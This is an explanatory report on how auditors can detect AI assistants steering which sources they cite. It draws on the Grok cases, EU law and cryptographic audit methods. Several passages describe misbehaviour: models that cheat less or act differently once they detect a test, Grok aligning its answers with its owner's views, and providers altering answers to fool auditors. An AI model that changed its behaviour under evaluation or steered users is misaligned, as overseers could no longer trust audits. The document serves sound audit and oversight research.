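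The auditor also has to rule out reputation. If the partner is famous and the other company is not, swapping the owners also swaps their reputations, and the result may reflect only a learned source preference. To check this, the auditor can repeat the test with 19 other companies that are about as large and well known as the partner but have no tie to the provider. If the assistant treated all 20 companies alike, the partner would show the largest effect by chance only 5% of the time.

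This version of the test needs documents that the auditor controls, so it works best on a model running in the auditor's own software. It could miss steering in the commercial product, because invented ownership won't trigger a rule in the provider's search engine that favours real paying customers. For the live product, an auditor can compare the assistant's selections before and after a real change, such as the start or end of a sales commission, much as Waldfogel did with Amazon's rankings. This comparison doesn't hold the content completely fixed, because a new partner may also start advertising more or publishing new pages.

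Even a clear result doesn't show who caused the skew or whether anyone intended it. The provider may have told the assistant to favour its partner, or an employee may have added the instruction without permission. An outsider may have planted favourable text in the model's training data. The model may also have learned from ordinary text to favour companies connected with its maker, without anybody intending it. All of these could produce the same results. The test shows who gains, which is good evidence about where to look next, but people often gain from things they didn't arrange.

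### Two cases from Grok

Two well-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both concern which sources an assistant should use, and neither was discovered through a statistical audit.

In February 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok 3 to print the instructions it followed when finding sources for a question about who spreads the most disinformation on X. eWeek reported that they included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction was real. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

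The instruction is about as direct as evidence of an aim can be, because it named the people it protected and the sources to leave out. A beneficiary test would probably have detected it too, because Grok would have kept documents accusing other public figures of spreading misinformation. But an auditor would have had to think of testing Musk and Trump during the short time the instruction was in place, and might then have mistaken the result for a filter against unreliable sources.

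The instruction still doesn't show whose aim it was. The company said an employee acted alone, and users had no way to check that. Babuschkin took the episode as a reason to keep the instructions open to users, and the case supports him on this, because without that access people might never have learned why those sources were missing.

The second case, from July 2025, involved no such instruction. The programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. According to Willison's *Grok* (2025), the visible record of its work showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance and searched his posts on X, finding 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok answered "Israel". The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) also reported that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before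 giving its own.

Willison obtained Grok's instructions and found no mention of Musk's views. For controversial questions, the instructions called for sources representing all parties. An auditor who read only the instructions would have found nothing wrong.

The behaviour also varied with the wording of the question and between users. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of searching for Musk, and answered "Palestine". An audit that used only impersonal wording could have missed the searches for Musk.

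Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's information about who owned xAI. A few days later, xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that when someone asked for the model's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis and published the change.

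Whether this counts as steering depends on how much one reads into the model's reasoning. If aligning an answer with the company's views counts as an aim, the aim was the model's, and a user who didn't open the search record wouldn't have known about it. Nobody at xAI seems to have asked for it. But the company benefited if users adopted its owner's opinions, so a beneficiary test could well have given the same result as deliberate steering would.

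### Does an audit see ordinary behaviour?

An auditor measures how an assistant responds to the auditor's own questions, but wants to know how it responds to other users. The responses can differ even when the provider is honest, because many models now detect when they are being tested.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was acting on it. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour, and an auditor needs both to correct a measurement.

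Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what an auditor might expect. OpenAI compared agents' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. If the same applies to retrieval, a model that misunderstands an auditor's purpose could look more skewed than it is.

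Other models do respond when a test is mentioned. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If a skew shrank in the same proportion as Fable 5.2's cheating, a skew of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.04 during an audit, and the auditor would need about 4,900 documents to detect it instead of 196.

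None of these experiments involved an assistant's choice of sources. A model may be less likely to suspect a test when it gets an ordinary request for mattress advice than when it faces a scenario built to tempt it. But it could recognize the test if it sees hundreds of similar requests from new accounts, or twenty mirrored documents that differ only in their owner.

Auditors can measure this problem by repeating part of an audit with and without a line that describes it as a test, as peralice did. If the results differ, the model is sensitive to being tested, and the auditor shouldn't take the main result at face value. Matching results are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test both times. A better check is for the auditor to have ordinary users, with their consent, ask the same questions from their own accounts, and then compare their results with the audit's.

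### Audits of providers that may not be honest

A provider might also treat an auditor differently on purpose. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scams and removed the ads those searches found, instead of checking ads systematically. The regulators' results then looked better than what ordinary users saw.

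One defence is for the auditor to collect independent evidence of how the system should respond. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied this for systems that give yes-or-no decisions in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The auditor compares the provider's responses with known answers for a set of reference cases. If the responses look fair but differ too much from the known answers, that suggests the provider has altered them. They prove that this works only if the reference cases are private, because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always find responses that appear both fair and honest.

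Godinot and colleagues add a way to hide which questions the auditor uses. The provider has to answer a large set of questions, and the auditor collects only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval that keeps the provider from learning which ones. A further safeguard can prevent the provider from changing its answers once the audit has begun.

Hiding the questions helps because the result of a small audit can depend on very few answers. Suppose two groups of users should get a recommendation for A equally often, and the auditor asks 200 questions for each group. Altering two answers is enough to conceal a difference of one percentage point. If these 400 questions are hidden among 4,000, a provider that can't tell which ones count would have to alter about 20 answers across the whole set to have the same average effect.

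The auditor catches the provider by finding an altered answer among the reference cases. If the provider alters m of n answers and the auditor holds k reference cases, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a reference case. With 200 reference cases spread among the 4,000 questions and q equal to 1, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching two altered answers and a 63% chance of catching 20. If the provider recognises half of the reference cases, the 63% drops to 39%, so the auditor has good reason to keep them secret.

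These methods don't transfer directly to assistants, whose answers vary from one run to the next, so a single different answer to a reference question proves nothing. The auditor has to compare averages, for example between the answers that audit accounts and volunteers received to the same questions on the same day. Detecting a ten-point gap in the share for A would again take about 392 independent documents from each group. Such a gap wouldn't prove deception, because established accounts may get different answers for ordinary reasons. To check for this, the volunteers could repeat some questions with memory turned off.

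Choosing audit questions carefully can't solve the whole problem either. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a provider that may change its model after an audit as long as the new one gives the same answers to the audit questions. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions does better than choosing them at random, because an answer to one question gives no information about the others. They argue that regulators should get more than black-box access.

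### What each kind of access can establish

The Grok cases show why an auditor should want several kinds of access. The instructions revealed the first case but would not have revealed the second, which was found through the search record.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Whether there is skew, and whether it follows the user, the source's name or the beneficiary | Which step produces it, and why |
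| Retrieval logs | Whether it enters through the queries, the search results, the pages opened or the citations | Why that step favours one side |
| Instructions | Whether someone told the assistant to favour or avoid something | What the model learned in training, and how the search engine ranks pages |

An auditor can use logs to narrow down the cause of a skew. If the assistant sends equally neutral queries about A and B, and the search engine returns mostly pages for A, the auditor should investigate the engine or the web itself. If the results are even but the assistant opens only pages for A, the cause must be the model or its instructions. If the assistant searches for "A advantages" and "B problems", the skew began in the queries, before the engine returned any pages.

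A log may also contain the model's written reasoning, as Grok 4's did. That reasoning can reveal an aim that appears in no instruction, but it may be incomplete or inaccurate, and auditors may not be able to rely on it in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

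Instructions are most useful to an auditor when they come with a record of who added each line, when, and who approved it. Such a record would have let an outsider check xAI's account of what happened in February 2025. The auditor can also run the assistant with and without a suspicious line to measure how much skew that line causes, since an instruction may have little effect.

Logs and instructions usually come from the company under investigation, and they can be wrong even if nobody means to deceive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to Social Science One, a project in which Meta gave scientists data that turned out to have consistency problems. Auditors should check a sample of the logs against answers that users saved themselves.

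To establish a company's aim, an auditor may have to examine contracts, records of training decisions and staff messages as well as the assistant. Outside researchers can rarely get these records, but a regulator or court sometimes can.

### What EU law requires and forbids

European law has begun to give auditors some of this access. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category carries the strictest duties and applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

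They list the duties that will apply to the search function: risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access and public reporting. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline, so as of early December 2026 these duties have not yet led to an audit of how ChatGPT selects its sources.

Article 40 is the part of the DSA most useful for detecting steering. It lets the Commission require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, and lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections, public health and consumer protection. A researcher who suspects steering on pensions or vaccines would therefore have a better case for access than one who suspects it on a single brand of mattress. How far these powers extend to an assistant's instructions and search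 logs will depend on how the Commission applies them. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many such questions.

The DSA doesn't impose a general ban on skewed retrieval. The EU's AI Act comes closer, but only for serious cases. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

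The ban covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator wouldn't always have to prove that the provider intended the distortion. How the technique originated still matters because of the word "purposefully", and it isn't obvious that choosing among true documents counts as manipulative or deceptive. The requirement of significant harm also excludes many cases, probably including the purchase of the slightly worse of two mattresses, though losing a large part of a pension may qualify.
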